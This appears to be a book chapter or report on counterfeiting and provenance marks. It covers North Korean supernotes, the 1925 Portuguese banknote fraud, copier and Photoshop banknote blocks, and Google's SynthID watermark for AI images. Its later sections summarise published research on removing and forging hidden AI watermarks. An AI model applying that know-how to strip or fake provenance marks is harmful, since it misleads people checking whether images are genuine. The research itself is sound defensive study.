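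There is less public evidence that North Korea printed the counterfeits. The US treated its evidence as intelligence and did not release it. Defectors described a government operation, but nobody corroborated their accounts. South Korea's intelligence service confirmed that the North had forged currency before 1998, then told legislators in 2006 that it had no evidence for later years. However, the US reportedly traced at least $140,000 of the notes South Korean police seized in 2005 to a batch made in North Korea in 2001.

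North Korea denied making supernotes, and some outsiders also doubted that it had. A Swiss report questioned whether the country could make notes of this quality, which the report considered better than the real ones. Other sceptics pointed to the cost of the equipment and the fact that the forgers kept producing new versions. One concluded that supernotes were an illegal printing of the genuine note, which would mean they came from a real banknote works. The difference in the paper counts against that theory, though the works could have bought its paper elsewhere.

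Nanto answered the sceptics by arguing that manufacturers generally sell such presses only to governments, and that the government of a country as closed as North Korea could hardly miss a central printing operation. This is a good reason to think a state was involved somewhere, but it doesn't show which one. North Korea is the leading suspect on the public record, but the evidence that it distributed the notes is much stronger than the evidence that it printed them.

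Criminal law makes forgery risky for most people but does little to deter a government, so the US put pressure on banks instead. In September 2005 the Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macao, as a money-laundering concern, partly for allegedly accepting counterfeit dollars from North Korean officials. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, Macao froze $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks in other countries cut off even legitimate North Korean traders. When the dispute over the frozen money ended in June 2007, North Korea promised to punish the counterfeiters and destroy their equipment. South Korean police still seized a large consignment of supernotes in the port of Pusan in 2009, though the notes could have been printed before the promise.

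### The Portuguese order of 1925

The Portuguese swindlers targeted the paperwork rather than the presses and plates. *The Portuguese Banknote Case*, an account from the London auction house Spink, describes how Artur Alves Reis planned the fraud while in jail for embezzlement in 1924. He learned that the Bank of Portugal, a private company with the sole right to issue notes in the country, kept poor records. *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis* (Wigan, 2004) reports that the bank also had no department responsible for catching duplicate serial numbers. Only the bank could bring a case against counterfeiters, so anyone who bought control of it could expect never to face one.

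Reis wrote a false contract in which the colony of Angola let him issue Portuguese banknotes there in return for arranging a loan. He had a notary certify it, and the French, German and British consulates added their authentication. The stamps were real and made the contract look official, but the officials who applied them did not know whether Angola had agreed to anything.

In December 1924 his associate Karel Marang, a Dutch businessman, took the papers to Waterlow & Sons in London. Waterlow had printed the bank's 500-escudo notes, which carried a portrait of Vasco da Gama, and still had the plates. Marang told the chairman, Sir William Waterlow, that only the bank's governor and his deputy knew about the deal, and that all letters to the bank should go through Marang. Sir William agreed. When he asked for the bank's permission to use its plates, Marang brought him a letter of consent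 that Reis had forged.

Several things could have stopped the order. Waterlow's agent in Lisbon wrote more than once that he believed it was illegal, but Sir William dismissed his objections. Sir William also sent one letter to the bank without going through Marang, but the bank never received it, perhaps because the swindlers intercepted it. When he later noticed that the serial numbers repeated those on notes Waterlow had already printed, another letter forged by the swindlers assured him that the bank intended this.

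Waterlow printed 580,000 notes, 200,000 in the first order and 380,000 in the second. It charged £1,500 for the first order, less than two old pence a note, and each note was worth about £5. Reis had no press to pay for, so his fixed costs were a set of forged documents and some travel, and his marginal cost was Waterlow's ordinary printing charge. For a forger without a press, deceiving the genuine printer was far cheaper than imitating its work.

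The notes were indistinguishable from the bank's own because they were printed from the same plates on matching paper. All the barriers that protect intaglio were in place, but the fraud succeeded because one man misjudged who was placing the order. Nikon's Z6III camera later failed in a related way when it signed false pictures with its own key.

### How the Portuguese fraud came to light

Reis had to work out the serial numbers and signatures from notes in circulation, and he got them wrong on 90,000 notes of the first order, which he dared not spend. He put the rest into circulation through currency dealers who bought foreign money on the black market. His helpers also deposited notes at suburban bank branches and withdrew genuine ones from the head offices. When a suspicious bank manager sent in one of the notes, the Bank of Portugal replied that it was good. In May 1925 the bank told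 the public that nobody had forged its notes.

By then Reis was setting up his own bank, which he used to buy shares in the Bank of Portugal. According to Wigan, he needed 45,000 voting shares for control and had 10,000 by early November. The newspaper *O Século* began asking how his bank could lend so much without taking deposits. In Porto, a teller at a money changer's noticed that the business was handling many brand-new notes with serial numbers out of order. Reis had ordered the notes shuffled to make them less conspicuous.

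The teller reported it, and over the weekend of 5 and 6 December the bank's governor led a search through the notes in Porto. The searchers found four pairs with the same number. One note in each pair had to be false, though nobody could yet tell which. A supernote has flaws that an expert can find, but the bank caught these notes only by comparing them with one another. Checking one of them against a complete register of issued numbers would not have exposed it, because its number was valid.

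Sources differ on how many of the notes reached the public. Spink gives a final total of 209,718, as does *A Colossal Fraud*, a 1939 newspaper history in New Zealand's digital archive, Papers Past. Wigan uses a round 200,000, and Casemine's *Waterlow & Sons Ltd v. Banco de Portugal*, a summary of the later court case, has 207,706. The first number fits the court's money figures best. At 500 escudos each and 96 escudos to the pound, 209,718 notes come to £1,092,281, exactly the face value included in the bank's loss. On that count, about one in four of the Vasco da Gama notes the bank had to deal with was false, compared with a few per million for modern counterfeits.

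### The recall and its cost

On Monday 7 December the bank announced that it was withdrawing every Vasco da Gama note and would exchange them for other money. It had issued 600,000. By the first deadline, 16 December, people had handed in 715,577, so at least 115,577 were false. The bank extended the exchange to 26 December, and the count of false notes rose to 195,556, which was still not the final total. Exchanging every note protected honest holders, but it also meant the bank paid out on the swindlers' notes.

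Waterlow's experts eventually showed the bank how to tell the two printings apart, which raised the question of when it could have stopped exchanging the notes. The Court of Appeal in London decided that it should have stopped before 16 December and cut the bank's damages to £300,000. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed by three votes to two. The majority accepted that ending the exchange abruptly could have destroyed confidence in the currency, and awarded the bank its full net loss of £610,392.

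The judges disagreed even more sharply about whether the bank had lost anything. The two dissenting judges reasoned that it had merely swapped paper for paper, at a printing cost of £8,922, because nobody could convert escudos into gold. The majority held that each new note gave its holder real purchasing power, for which the bank had received nothing. Sir Cecil Kisch, who wrote a book on the case, thought that most of the money the bank recovered was pure gain, because the public had borne the loss through higher prices. The case is an example of the second of Worstall's two crimes, making good money at the wrong mint.

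The fraud may also have contributed to the military coup that ended Portugal's republic in May 1926. Wigan estimated that the fraud added 5.9% to the country's cash and bank reserves, and argued that the loss of confidence in the government mattered more than the inflation. The historian Wheeler was less convinced, pointing out that the government of the day survived the scandal. The republic had gone through 45 ministries in 16 years, so it would probably have fallen even without Reis, though his fraud must have weakened it.

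### Redesign without a recall

The United States redesigned its notes but never recalled the old ones. In 1990 it added a security thread and tiny lettering, the first notable changes since 1929. In 1996 it issued a new $100 note with a larger, off-centre portrait and a watermark, at an estimated extra cost of $7.5 million to $10 million in the first year. The Federal Reserve took old $100 notes out of use as it received them, but people could still spend the rest.

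Several foreign police officials told GAO that this left forgers free to go on copying the old design. Counterfeiters in Paris had already done so after 1990, by dating their notes 1988 so that they needed no security thread. One US terrorism expert thought only a recall would get rid of the superdollar.

The Treasury had a strong case against a recall. Portugal recalled 600,000 notes of one design, presumably almost all within reach of its own banks. The US had $380 billion in circulation, possibly more than 60% of it abroad, where holders valued the dollar partly because it had never been recalled. Foreign holdings are in effect a free loan to the US government. A Treasury official estimated that a 1% drop in them would cost $75 million a year in revenue. At that rate, a 0.6% drop would cost as much in one year as the face value of all the supernotes that investigators had reported by 2009.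 Even a recall that completely ended the problem could easily have done more harm than the forgers did.

Redesign did not stop good counterfeits for long. Jur.ph's *Highly deceptive counterfeit $100 bills detected* reports that the Philippine central bank warned in July 2000 of highly deceptive copies of the new $100 note, on paper thinner and smoother than that of genuine notes. It is unclear whether those were intaglio prints, but supernotes did later imitate the redesigned notes. The US gave South Korea examples that copied the 2001 and 2003 series. In 2013 the Federal Reserve issued another new $100 note, which has a blue ribbon woven into the paper that a printing press alone cannot reproduce.

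The old notes remained legal tender, and forgers have kept counterfeiting them. Coin World's *Taiwan seizes millions in bogus older-generation $100 FRNs* describes the seizure of $11.04 million in false $100 notes, which a US Secret Service specialist matched to a batch from a 2006 case. The notes were not necessarily supernotes, but detectors at some local banks accepted them, while better machines at larger institutions rejected them.

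## The patterns that stop copiers and software from reproducing money

Few counterfeiters ever had a banknote press, and many came to rely on scanners, colour copiers and inkjet printers. Central banks could not restrict the sale of these ordinary machines the way governments restrict intaglio presses, so they put machine-readable signals into the artwork of their notes and asked manufacturers to build products that stop when they detect the signals.

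### The move to digital counterfeiting

Digital equipment was used in under 20% of the counterfeiting operations shut down in the United States in 1995 and 93% in fiscal 2001. Its share of the counterfeit notes detected in the country grew more slowly, from under 1% in 1995 to nearly 40% in 2002, according to the *Deterrence Fact Sheet*, a US government summary. A Secret Service official quoted in Route Fifty's *Secret Service stays on the trail of funny money* (2006) said that share had passed 50%.

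Digital counterfeiters were numerous and small, making up 93% of operations but producing only 40% of the notes. On those figures, each of the other operations made on average about 20 times as many notes as a digital one. That exaggerates the difference, because the two percentages come from different years and some of the notes came from presses abroad. Police can do much more good by raiding one offset printer with a warehouse than one teenager with an inkjet, and in 2002 the Secret Service seized digital equipment 555 times. It therefore made sense to try to stop digital counterfeiters before they printed anything.

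Mitchell, in *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, traces central banks' work on the problem to a study group on colour copiers and scanners, set up in the early 1990s by the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries. Notes were already protected by fine lines that spoil low-resolution copies. Lines 0.1 millimetres wide with equal gaps, the normal spacing in intaglio, come to about 127 per inch. A scanner taking 120 samples per inch cannot follow them, and records about 7 broad bands per inch that are not on the note. A scanner taking 600 samples per inch records the lines properly, so Murdoch (2006), in *Software detection of banknote images*, called this defence ineffective against modern equipment.

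### The rings that colour copiers recognise

The next step was a pattern that copiers could detect. The Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified it, although no central bank had announced it. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) reported that modern colour copiers would not copy many recent notes because they searched for five circles, each 1 millimetre wide, in a fixed arrangement. The name combines the constellation Orion with EUR, the code for the euro.

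The circles are usually yellow, which is hard for people to see on pale paper. But yellow ink absorbs blue light, so the circles look dark in the blue part of a scanned image. The copier compares each spot in the blue image with a template of a circle, then checks whether five of the matches have the right spacing. Designers work the circles into the picture. On one £20 note they were the heads of musical notes, and on the $20 note they are the zeros in small, scattered yellow 20s.

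The copier identifies money only by the circles. Clayton (2004) reported in *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers* that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet were enough to make the copier he knew of treat it as currency. Anyone can print the circles, and some issuers of cheques and title deeds do, so they don't show that a document is genuine. Someone who adds them to a harmless sheet of paper gains almost nothing, since they only stop people from copying it.

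### The Counterfeit Deterrence System

A forger can also reproduce a note without a copier, by scanning it, editing the image on a computer and printing it, with a different product for each step. In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised a separate system to counter this. Its sponsor is the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which now has 36 member institutions from 35 countries. Digimarc, a watermarking company in Oregon, developed the detector. Mitchell describes the signal as a digital watermark embedded in the note's artwork. This makes it a hidden watermark like those on AI images, but it also has to survive printing and scanning.

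A product with the Counterfeit Deterrence System stops when it detects a protected note and shows a message directing the user to a website about the rules for reproducing money. According to Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS*, Photoshop will not open detailed images of banknotes. Murdoch and Laurie (2004), in *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security*, also found the system in the image editor Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer software and Canon's scanner software.

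Manufacturers joined voluntarily, and the central banks kept quiet about it. The *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS*, a confidential draft of answers to likely questions, claims the cooperation of every major inkjet printer maker in the world without naming them. When it was written, millions of devices already had the system, and the group expected tens of millions by the end of 2003. The public found out in January 2004, when Photoshop customers complained. GCN (2004) reported that the central banks had asked Adobe not to publicise the feature.

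In *Cat's out of the bag*, Foster (2004) at the Federal Reserve forwarded an email sent that week by an Adobe manager to the Bank of Canada. The manager said that the expected outcry had begun and asked the bank to approve his reply to customers. He admitted that Photoshop would also block people who wanted to scan a note for a lawful purpose, and suggested that they get an approved image from their central bank. He defended the block by arguing that nobody reimburses the last holder of a counterfeit, who might be one of those customers.

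### Murdoch's tests

Steven Murdoch, then at Cambridge, wanted to know what the software was detecting. Digimarc's method was secret, but anyone with Photoshop could test which images it blocked. Murdoch published his results in *Software Detection of Currency* (2004).

The copier that researchers had tested blocked anything with the circles and nothing without them. Murdoch's images showed that the circles, though the obvious guess, did not play the same role in software.

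| Image | Circles in the image? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a £10 note, with every known set of circles | Yes | Opened |
| A very slightly larger part of the same note | Yes | Blocked |
| The larger part, with the circles blanked out | No | Blocked |
| Part of a new $20 note | No | Blocked |

The £10 images show that the circles were not sufficient, and the images without circles show that they were not necessary. Murdoch concluded that they were probably not even a factor. He also tested whether the software recognised a note's mix of colours, using an image with exactly the same colours in a different arrangement. The image opened, so colour alone could not be the trigger.

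He then cut squares of different sizes from a scan of a £20 note to find the smallest one the software still blocked, which was 319 pixels on a side, about 1.5% of the scan. The software also blocked small squares from several parts of the note, so the signal must repeat across the design. Murdoch and Laurie found that it was strongest in areas with very fine lines printed at varying angles, where one would expect a designer to hide a watermark. Murdoch also found the letters DMRC, Digimarc's stock symbol, in the program code, and news reports later confirmed the company's role.

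Ordinary pictures opened quickly and unaltered banknotes produced an error message after a short wait, but borderline altered notes took a few seconds longer. From these times, Murdoch inferred that the software runs a series of tests, starting with quick ones and moving on to slower, presumably more accurate ones. Each test contributes to a score, and the software stops once the score is high enough to block the picture or low enough to open it.

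Murdoch never managed to make the software block a picture that wasn't money. Adobe had insisted on this, rejecting earlier versions whose false positive rate was too high. If customers opened 50 million pictures a day (an invented figure), a false positive rate of one in a million would still interrupt ordinary work about 50 times a day. Missing a banknote doesn't directly harm Adobe, so the software errs towards letting notes through.

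### What the blocks depend on

The scheme works because a few companies make most of the printers, scanners and image editors that people buy, so a group of central banks can negotiate with all of them. The draft answers list "the potential for wide deployment in the PC industry" as one reason for choosing this system. But the scheme depends on manufacturers continuing to cooperate, and those that do receive little in return except complaints.

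In 2003 the European Union consulted on a law that would have required counterfeit-detection technology in any product that could capture or edit images for counterfeiting. Murdoch and Laurie questioned how far this duty would extend and whether it would cover general-purpose programming tools. They also saw a conflict with open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. Its licences can rule out a secret component, and if the detector were open, a counterfeiter could delete it. They added that this weakness might not matter if the aim was only to stop casual counterfeiting.

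Digimarc supplies the detector as compiled code, so even the companies that use it don't get the source. The system therefore depends heavily on one small firm. Digimarc's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 110 full-time employees, and the central banks' contract, which runs to the end of 2029, brought in 41% of the year's revenue. The secrecy is also incomplete, because every customer gets a working copy of the detector to experiment on. Murdoch learned a good deal that way.

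The best feature of the design is that the signal is part of the artwork a forger has to copy. A more faithful scan generally preserves the signal better, so the block is most reliable against someone who simply scans a real note.

The National Research Council concluded in 2007 that such blocks "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but are "not foolproof against a determined hacker". Both can be true because forgery has fixed costs. The home forger in the earlier invented example cleared $9 on each note and broke even after 56. If a block costs him another $1,000 in time and equipment, he needs 167 to break even. That would probably deter someone who wanted to print only a few notes, but it would hardly matter to someone who intends to counterfeit for years.

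There is little direct evidence of how many people give up. The council's model of counterfeit money includes notes that were never made because a machine blocked the copy, but nobody can count them. In 2005, home and office equipment still accounted for over half the counterfeit money passed in the United States, but manufacturers were still phasing the system in, so the figures don't settle the question. The central banks claimed only that the system raises the "cost, time, and visibility" of using a computer to counterfeit, as one layer of security among several.

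### Copier blocks and marks on AI images

Dennett's proposal that AI output carry a mark like the EURion constellation has some merit. Both schemes depend on machines reading a signal that people mostly overlook, and both fail if companies won't take part. Digimarc also says it uses the same watermarking technology for banknotes and for its commercial products, which include tools for showing where digital media came from.

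A forger has to hide the pattern from the copier only until he has his copy. Nobody in a shop looks for the circles or the watermark, so the finished fake is no worse without them. Someone using an AI image to deceive people, however, can remove its mark at any time after the generator has produced the file. The banknote pattern has to be detected only once, by a machine whose maker has agreed to look for it, while the mark on an AI image has to survive every later edit and upload, and is useless unless somebody eventually checks for it.

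AI marks also need more cooperation than banknote patterns do. Central banks put the signal on every new note themselves and need help only from equipment makers. A hidden watermark such as Google's SynthID works only if the company behind the generator adds it and websites or viewers look for it. Many generators come from companies or individuals with no reason to add one. Adobe blocked banknotes because central banks asked, whereas Anthropic added its labels in response to European law, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Adds Watermarks to Denote AI-Generated Content* (2026).

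Honest people also have much less reason to get around the banknote scheme. Few Photoshop users ever need to open a detailed picture of a banknote, and those who do can ask for an approved one, whereas many honest users of AI want its marks removed.

When a copier or program fails to block the copying of a banknote, the forger still has only a flat print. A cashier may feel that the ridges are missing, and a bank's counting machine will probably catch the print later. There is no comparable check for an AI image that has lost its marks, because most genuine photographs have no mark either.

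## SynthID, a hidden watermark on AI-generated images

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced SynthID in August 2023. SynthID is a family of hidden watermarks for images, video, audio and text. DeepMind built it to survive the crops, screenshots and uploads that a picture goes through after it is generated. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe the image version in detail in *SynthID-Image*. They work at DeepMind, so they know the system well but also have a reason to present it favorably.

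### How the mark gets into the picture

SynthID for images consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy with many pixels changed very slightly. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score, which is high if the picture probably went through the encoder. The decoder is the main part of the detector, and it needs neither the original picture nor the prompt that produced it.

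DeepMind trains the two networks together. Leaving out some technical detail, the training searches for an encoder $f$ and a decoder $g$ that make the average of

$$\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x))),\,+1\big) + \ell\big(g(\tau(x)),\,-1\big)$$

as small as possible, on the condition that $d(x, f(x)) \le \epsilon$. Here $x$ is a picture, $\tau$ is a random everyday edit such as a crop, and $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The left-hand term penalises the decoder for missing a marked picture after an edit, and the right-hand term penalises it for reporting a mark in an edited picture that never had one. The condition limits how different the marked copy may look from the original. No person designs the pattern. It is whatever the training produces.

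A looser limit $\epsilon$ lets the mark survive rougher treatment but may make it visible. The mark also carries a message, called the payload, and a longer payload is harder to recover. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, stores 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or one bit for about every 1,900 pixels. When several companies use the same system, the payload can distinguish their outputs.

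Reading the whole payload is harder than detecting the mark. After random everyday edits, SynthID-O recovered 99.59% of payload bits. If the errors were independent, all 136 bits would be correct only 57% of the time, because $0.9959^{136} \approx 0.57$. Errors probably cluster in the most damaged images, so the true share should be higher. A designer who relies on the payload still has to store the same information more than once. Google trains detection and payload reading separately, so an image with a garbled payload can still count as marked.

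Some other systems build the mark into the process that generates the picture. That can leave the quality untouched, but it ties the mark to one generator. Google has many generators and keeps replacing them, so it would have needed a different detector for nearly every one. It chose instead to add the mark after the picture is generated. This method works on the output of any model and is easy to update or switch off, but it slightly changes every picture and takes some extra computing time.

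DeepMind relied on people to judge whether the watermark was visible, because automatic measures of image quality missed obvious flaws. Team members compared the marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They were satisfied when they were right 40 to 60 percent of the time. Outside raters saw one version at a time and looked for flaws. Black-and-white photographs, logos and pixel art were the hardest to mark invisibly, because small changes stand out in them. Google can leave the most difficult images unmarked, such as those with almost uniform colour.

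### What has to stay secret

Gowal and colleagues described the training in general terms, but Google keeps the trained networks private. The encoder and decoder would both be useful to an attacker, whereas a digital signature scheme can make everything public except the private key. Somebody with a copy of the decoder could adjust a picture on their own computer until its score fell below the cutoff or rose above it.

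Secrecy gets harder to maintain as more companies join. Gowal and colleagues compared three arrangements: keeping both networks inside Google, offering them as a service to other companies, and publishing them. A customer of the service can see a picture before and after marking, and such pairs make attacks much easier. Makers of banknote presses have a similar problem because every press they sell has to be guarded, though a pair of pictures is easier to copy than a press weighing many tons.

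Attackers can also study as many marked pictures as they like, and if every picture had the same pattern, they could find it by comparing them. DeepMind therefore trained the encoder to fit the pattern to the content of each picture. It also recommends that the same prompt and random starting point always give the same marked result, so that nobody can generate one picture repeatedly and compare the marks.

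### From a score to an answer

The decoder's score has no meaning until somebody sets a cutoff. Gowal and colleagues favour comparing the score with those of pictures whose status is already known. If $n$ unmarked pictures are available, and $k$ of them score at least as high as the new one, they compute

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{n + 1}.$$

Suppose Google keeps 9,999 unmarked pictures for comparison (an invented number), and 4 of them score at least as high as an uploaded picture. Then $p$ is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%, and with a cutoff of 0.1%, the detector reports a mark. If 30 had scored as high, $p$ would have been 0.31% and the detector would not have reported one. With this method, the false positive rate is on average no higher than the cutoff, provided the comparison pictures resemble the ones people upload.

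The same calculation with marked pictures shows whether a score is too low for a picture that has the mark. A badly damaged picture's score may be too high for an unmarked picture and too low for a marked one, or within the range of both. In either case, the system can decline to answer. When the detector starts making mistakes, Google can replace the comparison pictures without retraining either network.

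### DeepMind's test of SynthID-O

DeepMind tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection researchers commonly use to test image software, and compared it with seven other models from five research projects. Every marked photograph went through 30 ordinary transformations, including rotations, crops, colour filters, noise, text overlays and compression. The researchers set each model's cutoff so that it would wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked photographs, on average, with the transformations at their harshest.

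The table shows the share of marked photographs that three of the models detected under those harshest settings. WAM, from Meta, was the next best method overall. StegaStamp is an older system with a more visible mark. Its figures are rounded because ties in its scores gave a narrow range.

| Type of edit | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 99.72% | 83.37% | about 67% |
| Colour changes | 100.00% | 84.00% | about 99.8% |
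| Added noise | 99.96% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Geometric changes, such as rotation | 99.97% | 76.04% | about 16% |
| Several edits combined | 98.06% | 55.96% | about 27% |

SynthID-O missed 28 of every 10,000 marked copies, and WAM missed 1,663. Most of that gap came from geometric changes, combinations of changes and colour changes. No model was best in every category. StegaStamp did slightly better than SynthID-O against noise, but raters found the most visible flaws in its images and the fewest in SynthID-O's.

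Here, "harshest" means the strongest setting of an ordinary edit, such as the largest crop. Nobody in this test was deliberately trying to remove the mark, so the results are strong evidence about whether it survives on social media but very little evidence about whether it survives a skilled attack. Google ran the test itself, and used the partner version rather than the system behind its public detector.

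The test is also too small to measure a very low false positive rate. At 0.1%, only about 10 of the 10,000 unmarked photographs would be flagged after any one edit. Google would need far more unmarked pictures to confirm a rate of no more than one wrong flag per million. DeepMind's researchers said they care about rates well below 1% and criticised earlier work for estimating such rates from assumptions instead of large samples.

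### Deployment and the public detector

Google marks the output of all its image generators. In October 2025 DeepMind counted over ten billion marked images and video frames. Google reported more than 100 billion images and videos in May 2026 and more than 180 billion that October, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Judging by the last two figures, Google marked roughly 570 million new files a day.

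OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026 and uses it alongside signed metadata, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao also use it, and Simons (2026) wrote in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that support for Apple was coming soon.

On 7 October 2026 Google opened its detector website to everyone. Until then, only selected testers could use it, although anyone could check files through Google's Gemini app. According to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), users have to sign in, and there is a daily limit on checks. The terms prohibit bulk checking by software. Google deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours. The site accepts 20 file formats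 and reports whether it detected a watermark. For video and audio, it also identifies the marked segments.

The mark has already helped to expose fakes. In summer 2026 people took screenshots of a fake image of the US senator Mitch McConnell in hospital and shared it across several platforms. That would have destroyed signed metadata, but the detector still found the watermark. In September the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found the mark in a picture of the home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a headscarf. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) attributed the picture to OpenAI's tools on that evidence. The people who made these fakes either didn't know about the mark or didn't bother to remove it, which makes them roughly equivalent to the National Research Council's opportunist counterfeiters.

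### What "not detected" means

A "not detected" result, like any missing AI label, doesn't show that a picture is genuine. For example, the generator's maker may have started using SynthID only after the picture came out, or ordinary edits may have removed the watermark. Google warns in its instructions for the site that the result does not entirely rule out AI.

A "not detected" result is more informative when more image generators take part. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of every 100 pictures people check are AI-generated, and that half of those come from participating companies. If the detector finds all 20 marked pictures and makes no mistakes, 80 pictures remain, of which 20 are AI-generated. A "not detected" result should then lower a user's estimate that a picture is AI-generated from 40% to 25%. If participating companies had made 36 of the 40, the estimate would fall to about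 6%. Google can therefore make this result more useful by recruiting other companies than by improving the detector's accuracy, because the detector is already close to perfect on images with ordinary edits.

For this reason, Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* recommends other checks, such as looking for garbled text or searching for earlier copies of the picture.

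### False alarms

People also misread positive results. Simons wrote that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file, but that depends on the false positive rate, which Google has not published for the website. Google says only that the system can flag unmarked content in very rare cases.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, as in DeepMind's test, the detector would wrongly flag 1,000 of every million unmarked files people checked. A million checks is realistic, because Google says it receives about a million requests a day to check files across its products, though some of those files do have the mark.

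The 1,000 errors matter more when there are fewer correct flags. If 100,000 of the million files had the mark, the detector would find 99,720 of them at SynthID-O's rate and wrongly flag 900 of the others, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be wrong. If only 1,000 of the files had the mark, the detector would find 997 and wrongly flag 999 at the same error rates, so half of its flags would be wrong.

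Most people who use the website have some reason to be suspicious, so marked files should be fairly common among their uploads. False positives would be a worse problem for a social media company that scanned every picture. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run on most of what people share online, and a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would mislabel a million out of every billion unmarked pictures. Companies that label pictures automatically would need a much lower rate, or would need to leave doubtful cases unlabeled.

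Two weeks after the public launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, though the people who posted them denied this. They could have been wrong, since someone else may have edited an image before it reached the politician's account, but Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that it found something to fix. Five cases cannot establish an error rate, but they matter because a false flag on a politician's photograph can start the kind of dispute that provenance marks are supposed to settle.

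Some reported errors came from the chatbot that relays the result. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found in July that Gemini seemed to repeat its answer for the first file in a conversation when users uploaded another. Google told the site on 16 July that it had resolved the problem. In January, The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) described contradictory answers about a picture of a crying activist that the White House had posted. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) tested a picture Gemini had made of two politicians with a McDonald's character. Gemini's response described the character as an addition but the photograph of the politicians as real.

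Novak's case is arguably the most worrying of these. The mark was there, but the chatbot added an explanation that the mark could not support. A user can't tell which part of such an answer comes from the detector and which the chatbot made up. The website avoids this with its two plain answers, so a separate site was worth building even though Gemini could already check files.

### Removing hidden watermarks

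An attacker's chances of removing a mark depend on what they have access to, so security researchers begin by stating what access they assume. An attacker may have only the marked picture, or access to a detector, or pictures from before and after marking, or a copy of the networks. Gowal and colleagues admit that perfect security is impossible, and aim to make large-scale attacks too expensive for people without inside access.

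The published results are discouraging for watermarks in general. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that requires neither access to a detector nor knowledge of which scheme marked the picture. Among schemes that build the mark into a picture's structure, which researchers had regarded as the most promising, the attack reduced the best detection rate to 43%. The winning entry in a 2024 competition to remove hidden watermarks, described by Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), removed 95.7% of the marks with negligible loss of quality. Some contestants in that competition knew which scheme they were facing and others did not.

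These rates come from research schemes, so we can't infer from them how often the same methods would work on SynthID, which withstood ordinary edits far better than other published systems. But DeepMind trains SynthID's encoder to change the picture as little as possible, so the removal proof that NIST cites appears to apply to it. DeepMind says it tested the mark against AI models that rebuild a picture and made sure it survived the weaker, freely available ones, but it makes no such claim about the strongest.

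In April 2026 a software developer who goes by Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID. Weatherbed reported in The Verge, in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, that Aloshdenny had worked with 200 images from Gemini and had no inside access. He said his work made it possible to strip the mark from a picture or insert it into another one. Google denied this, and its spokesperson Myriam Khan said it was incorrect that the tool could "systematically remove SynthID watermarks".

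The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Aloshdenny says he never removed the whole mark but disturbed it enough that the detector stopped recognising it, which he took as a sign of good engineering. Google denied only that the tool works systematically, so it may still work sometimes. Weatherbed did not try the tool, and concluded that SynthID had not been broken so badly that an unskilled person could defeat it with a download. Nobody in the exchange gave a success rate on a large, varied set of pictures, so the claim is hard to assess. For a deceiver, though, confusing the detector is as good as deleting the mark, as long as the published result is "not detected".

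An attack that damages a mark without removing it can leave traces. When the decoder reads a payload, it can test which of the messages in use are compatible with what remains. An untouched picture should match only one, while a tampered picture may match several. Gowal and colleagues found that the number of matches often indicates tampering. A checker with access to this number could report that the mark was damaged, which is more useful than reporting that there was no mark. The public website doesn't report damage. Damage also wouldn't prove bad intent, because heavy compression can have a similar effect.

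Computer scientists who study these attacks disagree about whether watermarking is worthwhile. In TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks*, published after SynthID's launch, Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland doubted that watermarking was a good use of a company's resources and suggested that people might have to get used to being unable to flag AI images reliably. His colleague Tom Goldstein thought it "OK to have a system that can only detect some things", since it would still catch less sophisticated fakes. The cases from 2026 support Goldstein's view. The fake hospital picture, for example, spread widely with its mark intact. But these cases can't establish how many deceivers fail, because pictures whose marks have been removed are never counted.

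### Forging hidden watermarks

Wang and colleagues forged a watermark from a single marked picture, and in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2025) did the same with marks built into the generation process. Besides the picture, their attacker needed an unrelated image generator, but not access to the company's own model.

DeepMind's main protection is to make the mark depend on the picture. During training, it penalizes the encoder for producing a pattern that would work on other pictures. A digital signature similarly fits only one hash, but SynthID's link between mark and picture is just a tendency that training encourages, and it has to be loose enough for the mark to survive cropping.

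A company can also expose forgery by storing a compact description of every picture it generates and checking whether a marked picture resembles one of them. If a photograph has Google's mark but matches nothing in Google's records, somebody has probably forged the mark. But the store grows with every picture, and a larger store produces more accidental matches. At more than half a billion new files a day, Google could probably keep the descriptions only for a limited time. A forgery of an old picture's mark would then look the same as a genuine mark whose record had expired.

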